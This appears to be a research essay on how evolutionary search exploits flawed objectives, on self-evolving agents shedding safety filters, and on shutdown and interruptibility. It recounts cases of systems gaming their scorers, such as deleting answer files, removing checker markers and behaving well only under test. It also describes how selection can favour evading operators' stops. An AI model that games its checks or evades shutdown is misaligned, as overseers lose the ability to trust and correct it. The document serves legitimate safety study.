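In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the world as a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level, and assume that the proxy rises with some of them and ignores the rest. They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest level. If an ignored attribute were any higher, the optimiser could take resources from it and raise the proxy further.

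In an invented example, the pump plant has 100 hours a week to divide between production (x) and maintenance (y). The true value is √x + √y, so each extra hour on either adds less than the one before. The search counts only production.

| Production hours | Maintenance hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the plant starts with too little production, the crude objective improves the plant for a while. Managers who checked at 50 hours would conclude that the objective was working, but the search would continue to 100 hours.

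How much the company loses depends on how low the neglected attribute can go. Here the loss is moderate, because the formula treats zero maintenance as merely worth nothing. If zero maintenance destroyed the plant, the loss would be total. The theorem also requires the attributes to compete for something. If worn bearings don't help the pump count, selection won't favour programs that wear them out, although it won't remove them either. Finally, the theorem requires the search to run until it settles, and real searches often stop early.

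### What happened in real searches

The mathematics describes what selection does with an exploit once one exists. The best-known evidence that ordinary objectives contain exploits is a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues. They asked for submissions on mailing lists for researchers who work with evolving programs, received 90 and selected 32. About half of their categories cover failures, in which the objective didn't match what the researchers wanted or the search exploited a bug. The others cover valid but surprising solutions and parallels with biology.

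Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced small creatures that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah closed this gap by measuring how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores then improved almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Karl Sims had a similar problem in 1994, when he scored creatures by average speed and got tall, rigid ones that toppled over. He fixed this by letting each creature fall before he started measuring.

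GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely the output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, but the researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them every candidate received a perfect score. The researchers fixed such cases by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

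In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. He found nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The winning programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a violent stop as a perfectly gentle one.

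The same thing can happen in hardware. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that oscillates at 25 kHz. They rewarded circuits for producing any signal, matching the target frequency and holding it steady. One circuit got an almost perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit was a radio receiver with no oscillator. It amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to look stable during each two-millisecond measurement.

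These stories show that the mechanism is real and occurs in many kinds of search, but not how common it is, because nobody counted the searches that produced no story. Ninety submissions could have come from 900 searches or from 900,000, a rate of 10% or 0.01%. The researchers chose what to submit, and the editors then picked a "greatest hits" collection from the submissions. Other biases make exploits look rarer than they are. Papers usually report only the final successful experiment, so researchers never write down most failures, and nobody can submit an exploit they didn't notice. Lehman and colleagues leave the question of how common exploits are to future surveys.

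In an experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect reward functions for several simulated tasks. Optimising these functions led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. But they wrote the functions to study the problem, so the figure doesn't measure how often engineers' own objectives fail.

### Inherited exploits and lost safeguards

In an evolutionary search, an exploit persists in the descendants of the candidate that first had it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or program structure to score better, without a person approving each change. Restarting an ordinary agent clears a malicious instruction that someone has slipped into it, but a self-evolving agent may already have saved the instruction in its memory or built it into a tool, and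 later versions then inherit it.

They also argue that selection can remove safeguards. A safety filter takes time to run and blocks some outputs that would have scored well. Unless the fitness function rewards the filter, a variant without it scores higher and leaves more descendants. This can happen without an attacker or an agent that aims to remove the filter.

How fast this would happen depends on the selection method. Suppose dropping the filter raises the score by 1%. If a candidate's chance of reproducing is proportional to its score, variants without the filter need about 920 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. With a 10% advantage, they need about 96. Tournament selection depends only on which score is higher, so if the scores are exact, even a 1% advantage lets a single variant take over a population of 1,000 in 13 generations. Random noise in the scores slows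 this down.

The argument works only if the search can alter the safeguard. Lin and colleagues think the danger is greatest in agents that can rewrite the routine they use to modify themselves. They expect a weaker version of the problem in systems such as AlphaEvolve, where the designers control the outer loop. A gate that fails every candidate without the filter would also reverse the advantage of lacking it.

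Their claim that evolution almost never gives up a capability is too strong for evolutionary search in general. An exploit spreads because it raises the score, and it usually stops doing so when researchers correct the score. But a capability can sometimes persist after it stops being useful. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated organisms that had evolved to secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. When the researchers made the substance more burdensome to produce, most populations soon lost the genes for it, but some kept them every time the experiment was repeated. In those populations, the genes overlapped with others that the organism needed, so a mutation that removed one usually damaged the other. An exploit might likewise survive a corrected score if removing it would damage useful code. Designers could also protect a safeguard by making the program depend on it.

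Lin and colleagues argue for much more than they measured. They tested 40 attacks on two open-source agent frameworks. In Hermes, which is built around self-evolution, all 40 persisted, and the security scanner blocked only one on the self-evolution route. This is good evidence that Hermes retains harmful material planted by an attacker, but the tests didn't measure how often exploits arise without an attacker or how often selection removes a safeguard. Lin and colleagues also divide self-evolving systems into 25 combinations of component and stage and rate 17 as critical, but this is their own classification, not a count of failures.

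### Whether such failures are harmless and quickly noticed

In most of the published cases, nobody got hurt. Simulated creatures fell over, a researcher noticed, and the team changed how it scored them. A sceptic can accept that selection exploits gaps in an objective and still point to this lack of harm.

Many of these exploits were harmless because they worked only inside the simulator. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used an evolutionary method to train a player inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The player learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. The trick was useless in the real game, which doesn't have this flaw. Feldt's braking programs would have failed their first physical trial, though that failure might have destroyed an aircraft.

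An exploit can do more damage if it works on the real machine and the score omits its side effects. The clearest example comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers trained a controller to hold plasma steady in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. The controller succeeded for two seconds on the real machine, partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put the structure under heavy mechanical strain. No engineer would have used the coils that way, but the objective included no penalty for strain. The physicists asked the team not to run the controller again because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

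The reactor survived because people who knew the machine were watching a short experiment. This supports the sceptic's claim that experts notice problems, but it also shows how much safety depends on them. The controller had done its task, so a team that looked only at plasma stability would have recorded a success.

The claim that people notice quickly is harder to test, because the collections contain only exploits that somebody noticed. The exploits noticed fastest tended to look ridiculous or score suspiciously well, but others looked like progress. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40% of its games of NetHack, a dungeon game. Earlier methods had often failed to reach the Oracle. Recordings showed that the agent stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations. This made every monster keep changing its appearance,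 and the scoring program accepted any monster that looked like the Oracle.

Evolutionary searches judged by other AI systems have had the same problem. A system called ACES was designed to fill an archive with varied programming puzzles, and a language model labelled each puzzle by the skills it required. The model that wrote the puzzles began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't need, and the labelling model accepted those comments as accurate. The archive filled with mislabelled, irrelevant code until the researchers hid the comments from the labelling model. In Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, many of the highest-scoring prompts had produced answers that the classifier wrongly judged unsafe.

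An exploit can also spread through a population before anyone checks for it. If a computer scores a whole generation at once and each evaluation takes ten minutes, an exploit can fill a population of 1,000 in a little over two hours. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve soon checked only about once a day. In a simulator, the delay wastes some computing time. If the pump company scores its programs on the real plant, programs that use the exploit run the machines until somebody checks.

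## Whether evolutionary search can produce a capable system with harmful goals

A program that exploits a faulty pump count can wreck a plant without being clever. The larger fears involve a system with much greater abilities, and often one with goals its makers don't share. Ability and harmful goals are separate matters, since a search could produce a system that is brilliant at engineering but has no harmful goals, or one with a harmful tendency and no means of acting on it.

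### The argument from natural evolution

Evolution selected organisms for reproductive success and eventually produced people who could build aircraft. Hans Moravec, David Chalmers and others have argued from this that engineers can probably produce human-level AI. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument. The general version is that a blind process produced human intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will solve it by some method. The more specific version is that genetic algorithms on fast enough computers could repeat what evolution did.

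Both versions assume that intelligence wasn't a fluke. Its appearance on Earth may not be evidence for that, because of a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom point out. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it had evolved.

Philosophers disagree about whether our own evolution is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were random members of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every member of that class finds intelligence in its own past, however rarely intelligence evolves, so finding it in ours is not evidence either way. The self-indication assumption adds that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. About 10^1000 times as many observers exist if intelligence evolves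 easily than if it hardly ever does, so somebody who started at even odds would become almost certain that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom concede that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable.

Without the second assumption, the best evidence comes from abilities that evolved outside the human line, because observers could exist even if those abilities had never evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. These abilities therefore probably didn't require astronomical luck, though other steps in evolution may have.

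It could have come earlier or later, though. All these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think the argument still holds in a weakened form. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes their conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

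### How much computation evolution used

Even if intelligence evolves easily, repeating the process could cost too much. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost from nervous systems, since a computer would have to simulate brains in order to score them. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes 10^24 neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10^25. Simulating one neuron for one second takes anything from a few operations to about 10^10, depending on the detail. To replay a billion years of this in one year, they calculate, a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. (The inputs they list actually multiply to a lower end nearer 10^34.)

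A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the whole replay would take between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth somehow continued, training runs would reach the lower figure after about 17 years and the upper one after about 35.

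Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, and selection often worked against intelligence because large brains use energy and mature slowly. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, avoiding such waste could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The table shows the compute needed to replay evolution as a multiple of that used to train Grok 4.

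| Savings over natural evolution | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 6 million | 6 × 10^19 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 60 | 6 × 10^14 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | Far below 1 | 0.6 |

Depending on the row of the table, evolving intelligence from nothing is either infeasible or already feasible. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial environment built to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, but nobody has tested this at close to the necessary scale.

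### Starting from a language model

Engineers can now use a language model that can already program to propose the changes in an evolutionary search, so the search no longer has to start from nothing.

Evolutionary search with a language model uses far less computing than training a large model, which suggests that the ability comes mainly from the training. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that a set of searches that together proposed 8,000 programs used 194 million tokens (word fragments) on average. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the set would take about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a ten-millionth of Grok 4's training run.

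Small searches of this kind can still achieve a lot. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A newer system, EvoX, also evolves its rule for selecting programs.

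The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, applies evolutionary search to coding agents. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one, has it rewrite its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed the same, so these gains came from better editing tools and working methods. The researchers also tried to evolve agents that made fewer false claims about having used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for, despite explicit instructions not to.

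### What the search adds to the model

If most of the ability comes from the model, asking it for many separate attempts might work nearly as well as evolutionary search. Researchers usually test this by letting both methods generate the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues at IBM argue that this comparison favours evolution. Each evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, so in their logs a proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000.

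They compared three evolutionary systems on five tasks, using the same small language model throughout, and removed programs that had cheated. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best score from independent sampling. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading points out (Heilbronn problem) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
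| Packing circles into a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Copying data between clouds | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Running language models on shared processors | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution was clearly better on only one of the five tasks, the Heilbronn problem, where the aim is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. A good arrangement of points can be improved repeatedly. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as another edit.

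However, the comparison's token budget covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary logs, and evolution was still improving at that point while sampling had nearly levelled off. Oved and colleagues therefore treat their margins as lower bounds. Results from such a short search offer little reassurance about a long one with a large budget.

A companion paper from September, *Evolution or Illusion?*, by the same lead authors, found that the ranking of the three systems changed with the number of runs. On one task, the system that looked worst after one run was the best after forty. More runs also revealed a cheat in the transaction task, where a system called AdaEvolve produced a program that scheduled one transaction out of every hundred and skipped the rest. The evaluator gave it more than four times the best earlier score. Only two of the forty runs produced this cheat, so a team that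 ran the search once would have had a 95% chance of missing it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

Independent sampling doesn't remove this danger. Somebody who generates 8,000 programs and keeps the highest-scoring one is still selecting on the score, and can still pick a program that cheats. The IBM results reduce how much of these systems' ability we can attribute to evolution, but they give little reason to doubt that combining a capable model with a crude objective is risky.

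### Evolving the model itself

Evolution strategies change a model's weights, so they could also change its general tendencies. Qiu and colleagues tested them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 31.2% of the puzzles before fine-tuning, 55.1% after the better of two kinds of reinforcement learning, and 66.8% after evolution with a population of only 30.

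Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different result. They used the same evolutionary code on two small models and four tasks, and reinforcement learning did better in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by about four percentage points or less. One model that both teams used reached 14.8% on Countdown with reinforcement learning in the earlier study and 56.4% in the later one, so evolution's apparent lead may depend a lot on how the first team set up reinforcement learning.

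Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution damaged what the model already knew. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on an older test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10%, and it kept falling after the Countdown score had stopped rising. After 500 steps, the weights had moved about a thousand times as far as under reinforcement learning. If safety training can fade in the same way, a company that evolves a model towards a narrow objective could accidentally weaken the model's refusals. This is a guess, because the team tracked only one existing ability in one small model.

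In both studies, evolution adjusted a model that gradient descent had already trained. Sarkar and colleagues used evolution to train a small language model from scratch. It predicted text slightly better than a comparison model trained by gradient descent, at 3.40 bits per character against 3.58. Both scores are poor, about as good as guessing each letter of English from only the letter before it. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) has since tested the same method on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but to train existing models further.

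Qiu and colleagues also report less reward hacking under evolution. They wanted a model to give shorter answers, and for each question they had the shortest correct answer, s. The reward for an answer y depended only on its length:

R = −|length(y) − length(s)|

The reward depended only on the answer's length, so if the question asked for a primary colour and the target answer was "Red", any three characters earned full marks. Without a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model, reinforcement learning sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolutionary search earned similar rewards without the penalty, and the team saw no reward hacking.

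Their explanation is that evolution rewards the average performance of many slightly different models, so a trick that works only with exactly the right weights fails in most of them and scores poorly. They call this the main reason, but also write that researchers still need to work out the mechanisms behind such differences. Averaging would not protect against a trick that works in all of the models, and an evolution strategy produced the Q\*bert player that found the endless-points bug. The sample is also small. The two evolutionary settings they report had four runs each, and eight runs without hacking are compatible with a hacking rate of about 30%.

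### Selected for a result, or pursuing it

An evolutionary search that keeps high-scoring systems doesn't necessarily produce a system whose goal is a high score. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants, yet people mostly want food, sex, company and status, and many use contraception. Those desires led to children in the conditions in which they evolved, and they persist now that people can satisfy them without having children.

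A pump controller might likewise contain a rule such as "run the fast line whenever pressure is low". The search kept the rule because it raised the count, but nothing in the controller represents the count. If the controller were moved to a plant where the fast line produces scrap, it would keep running that line.

Writers on AI risk use this analogy to warn that developers can't choose a system's goals by choosing its objective. It also counts against the field's best-known story, about a machine obsessed with making paperclips. If selection for children didn't produce creatures obsessed with having as many as possible, selection for paperclips may not produce such a machine.

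The analogy has weak points. Natural selection changes genes, and the brain that those genes build then learns for decades from experiences that selection doesn't score. An evolution strategy changes the network's weights directly, which leaves less room for behaviour to drift from what the search rewarded.

Language models also differ from our ancestors in a way that suggests greater danger. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour those who aimed at it. A language model has read a great deal about tests, scores and reward functions, and selection can favour a candidate that works out how its evaluator operates and tailors its behaviour to score well. Wang and colleagues describe recent evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. A model that has learned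 this is closer to pursuing the score than any animal is to pursuing fitness.

### Designs, programs and agents

How much goals matter depends on what the search produces. An evolved design, such as a bracket, can break and injure someone, but it does nothing by itself, so it has no behaviour to stop.

An evolved program acts for as long as somebody runs it. A pump controller with fixed rules could burst a pipe months after the search ended, and would do so again if the same conditions returned. But if the engineers blocked its way of raising the count, it wouldn't look for a new one.

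Evolutionary search might produce a capable system with harmful goals if it evolves an agent. An agent takes a sequence of actions towards a goal, usually with tools, so it can respond to an obstacle by trying something else. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine are an example, and someone could take the best one from the archive and use it on other projects. Of the three products, only the agent could plausibly keep pursuing a harmful goal in ways that nobody had seen during the search.

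The categories overlap, because an evolved program can call a language model, which gives it much of an agent's flexibility. Many current searches also contain an agent from the start, because the language model that proposes the changes is one. Its abilities don't depend on the search succeeding, so if it can run commands or reach the internet, it could do damage while every candidate is still mediocre.

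### Whether simple objectives produce single-minded maximisers

The paperclip story needs an extreme kind of agent, one that always takes the action it expects to raise one quantity the most. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains why such an agent would be dangerous with almost any goal. Somebody who wants everything to be red and somebody who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with red cubes. But if both projects need all the available energy, the two people are in conflict, and each has a reason to take control of that energy.

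A simple objective might seem likely to produce such an agent, because a fitness function gives a single number, often with no upper limit, and selection always favours a higher score. If the test conditions vary a lot, an agent that understands the score and plans for it should beat one with fixed habits. Grace lists two further reasons people give for expecting strongly goal-directed AI. One is that customers will pay for systems that can work out for themselves how to achieve an objective. The other is that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, which would bring it closer to a maximiser.

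She replies that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees. A better one might also open the windows, and an extreme one would build a mining empire to pay for research into heating. A large collection of "if this, then that" rules could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to tidy it. She calls systems like this weak pseudo-agents and thinks many customers would prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

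She also doubts that fixing inconsistencies in an agent's preferences always brings it closer to being a maximiser. Imagine an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. The pressure towards consistency may be real, but nobody has measured how strong it is or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require.

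Another of Grace's arguments applies less well to evolutionary search. Some writers claim that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace compares this to drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose. Systems that learn from many examples of faces hardly ever make that mistake, so systems that learn values from examples may not leave out boredom either. A one-line fitness function, however, is written from memory, so it leaves out whatever its author forgot, and searching longer won't restore it. Grace's argument is more reassuring if the search starts from a language model, which has learned a good deal about what people care about, provided that selection doesn't erode that knowledge.

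Selection can also work against agents that would do anything to raise their score. If people watch the candidates and delete any that do obvious harm, an agent that injures workers to raise output gains a little before it is deleted, and its line ends there. Seizing control of everything might earn an enormous score, but only if it succeeds completely, and every failed attempt ends in deletion. An agent that spends computing time planning a takeover also falls behind one that spends it running pumps. This argument assumes that abilities grow gradually and that overpowering humanity is hard. If so, a closely supervised search resembles dog breeding, which has produced mostly docile animals.

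How well this works depends on how often people catch the harm. If a harmful trick raises a candidate's score by a fraction g, people catch and delete it with probability c, and candidates reproduce in proportion to their scores, then selection favours the trick when

(1 + g)(1 − c) > 1

A trick that adds 10% to the score spreads if people catch it less than about 9% of the time, and one that doubles the score spreads if they catch it less than half the time. Such supervision removes blatant harm but leaves subtle harm, and it may favour agents that behave well only where someone is likely to look. If the search runs entirely in a simulator with no workers to injure, the chance of catching that kind of harm, c, is zero, and selection doesn't discourage it.

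## What an off switch has to do, and how selection can work against it

People who catch a harmful candidate still have to stop it. The pump company might need to stop a search, shut down a control program that already runs the plant, or undo what that program has done. One switch rarely does all three. Ending the search leaves any program already installed in the plant running, and shutting down that program doesn't repair a burst pipe.

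### What a stop requires

A stop prevents harm only if someone notices the trouble, someone decides to act, the signal works, it works in time, and nothing interferes with it. At the plant, these conditions might mean the following.

| | Stopping the search | Stopping the installed program | Undoing its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | An engineer inspects the top candidates | An operator sees odd behaviour, perhaps months later | Somebody traces the damage to the program |
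| Someone decides | The company loses some computing time | The company loses output | The company pays for repairs and may have to admit fault |
| The signal works | One command ends the process | The command reaches every copy | Repair crews, spare parts and backups exist |
| It works in time | Before anyone installs the winner | Before a pipe bursts | Before the damage becomes permanent |
| Nothing interferes | Candidates can't alter the search software | The program can't override the cut-out | The damage doesn't spread faster than crews can repair it |

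Delays add up. If managers check the plant once a day, take two hours to agree to lose a shift's output, and need ten minutes to shut down the line, a fault can run for just over 26 hours.

An agent that receives stop requests as text also needs a way to check who sent them. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShutdownMod* that the agent may otherwise mistake a real request for an attack. It may also obey a forged one, which would let an outsider halt the plant.

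Even the meaning of "off" can be unclear. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that has started constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Dropping control of its heavy machinery immediately may endanger people nearby, but if the system has to take down what it has built, parts of the system must stay active for hours or days.

### How scoring can select against being stopped

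Stopping a candidate during the search can also change which candidates win. Suppose operators halt any trial that looks dangerous. Variant A scores 100 in a full trial, but operators stop 20% of its trials. Variant B scores 90, and operators stop 5%. The winner depends on what the evaluator does with the stopped trials.

| Treatment of stopped trials | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
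| Count as zero | 80 | 85.5 | B |
| Count as half a full trial | 90 | 87.75 | A |
| Discard and rerun | 100 | 90 | A |

When stopped trials count as zero, selection favours the variant that operators stop less often. This happens even if neither variant has a wish to survive or any information about the switch. B's advantage is about 7%, so if candidates reproduce in proportion to their average scores, B's share of the population grows from 1% to 99% in about 140 generations.

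This may be what the company wants, since operators might stop B less often because it keeps the pressure lower. But B might instead report pressure readings a little late, so that operators miss the danger, or delay the stop signal until the trial has ended. All three raise the average in the same way.

Discarding stopped trials removes the reward for evading the operators, but it also removes the reward for being safe, which matters if A is the variant that runs the machines closest to failure. Discarding also distorts the sample. If operators mostly stop A on busy days, when it copes badly, its score will come mostly from quiet days. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) warns that removing interrupted episodes from a learner's experience is likely to introduce a bias.

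Averaging scores over more trials can strengthen selection against being stopped. If the search compares one trial of A with one trial of B and counts stopped trials as zero, A wins about 80% of the time, because it wins whenever operators let it finish. If the search compares averages over five trials, B wins about 57% of the time. Adding trials to reduce noise therefore also makes selection more sensitive to a small difference in how often operators intervene.

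Automatic limits can fail in the same way. Lehman and colleagues describe a fitness function that limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent runaway computation. Under this limit, the program-repair system GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

### The organisms that played dead

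The clearest case of selection against a safeguard comes from Charles Ofria's work with Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs, called digital organisms, compete to reproduce. Organisms that perform certain tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Faster copying could have confused the results, so he tried to block every mutation that sped it up.

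Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have stopped copying rates from improving. They stayed flat at first but later began to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves. They therefore looked harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

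He then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. The system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so a mutant that passed once could leave exact copies that were never tested.

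The fix that worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and delete any organism as soon as it copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms were then checked continuously in the environment where they lived, instead of once under separate test conditions.

Although this is one researcher's account of one experiment, it shows that programs far too simple to plan can evolve to behave well under inspection and differently elsewhere. Ofria could measure the forbidden behaviour directly in the main environment, but the pump company can't do that if it doesn't know which behaviour to measure.

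### Learning from interruptions

A single agent can learn the same bias within its lifetime through reinforcement learning. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, the owner shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

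Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as it would if it were never going to be interrupted again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, describes the goal as agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". Orseau and Armstrong first treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions, so that it no longer appears to be part of the task. Whether the agent still learns to avoid interruption depends on the learning rule.

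Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · (highest Q among the next actions)

Sarsa: r + γ · (Q of the next action actually taken)

Here r is the reward just received and γ discounts later rewards. If a person forces the robot to halt, Sarsa uses the value of halting, which lowers its estimate of the actions that led there. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action even if the robot didn't take it, so the forced halt doesn't lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. During an interruption, the changed version uses the action that the agent itself would have chosen.

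They also prove that an idealised agent, which learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. So an agent doesn't necessarily resist interruption just because it is highly capable.

The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the override must sometimes fail on purpose during learning, though less and less often. Under one schedule the proofs allow, the override would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. The proofs also assume that the reward function is correct, which the pump company can't assume.

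Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible, and this is the most important gap for evolutionary search. An evolutionary search has no step-by-step estimate to correct, so any score lost to a stop lowers the trial's total. A company using a simulator could let each stopped trial run on and count the full score, but A would then win again, still doing whatever made operators stop it. A better remedy would be to penalise the dangerous condition, such as excess pressure, using a sensor that the candidate can't influence. This works only for dangers that the company knows how to measure.

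### The off-switch game

None of the above requires foresight. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to program a simple agent to shut down when someone presses a button. The problem changes when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, persuading people not to press it, or building other agents that have no button. Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" sums up the motive, which is that an agent can't achieve its goal after it is shut down.

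*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an agent would leave its off switch enabled. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off has a value of 0, whether the robot or the human does it.

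Suppose that the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better because the human blocks the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Now let the overseer make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

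Deferring: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 40%, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. The advantage of deferring also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
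| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

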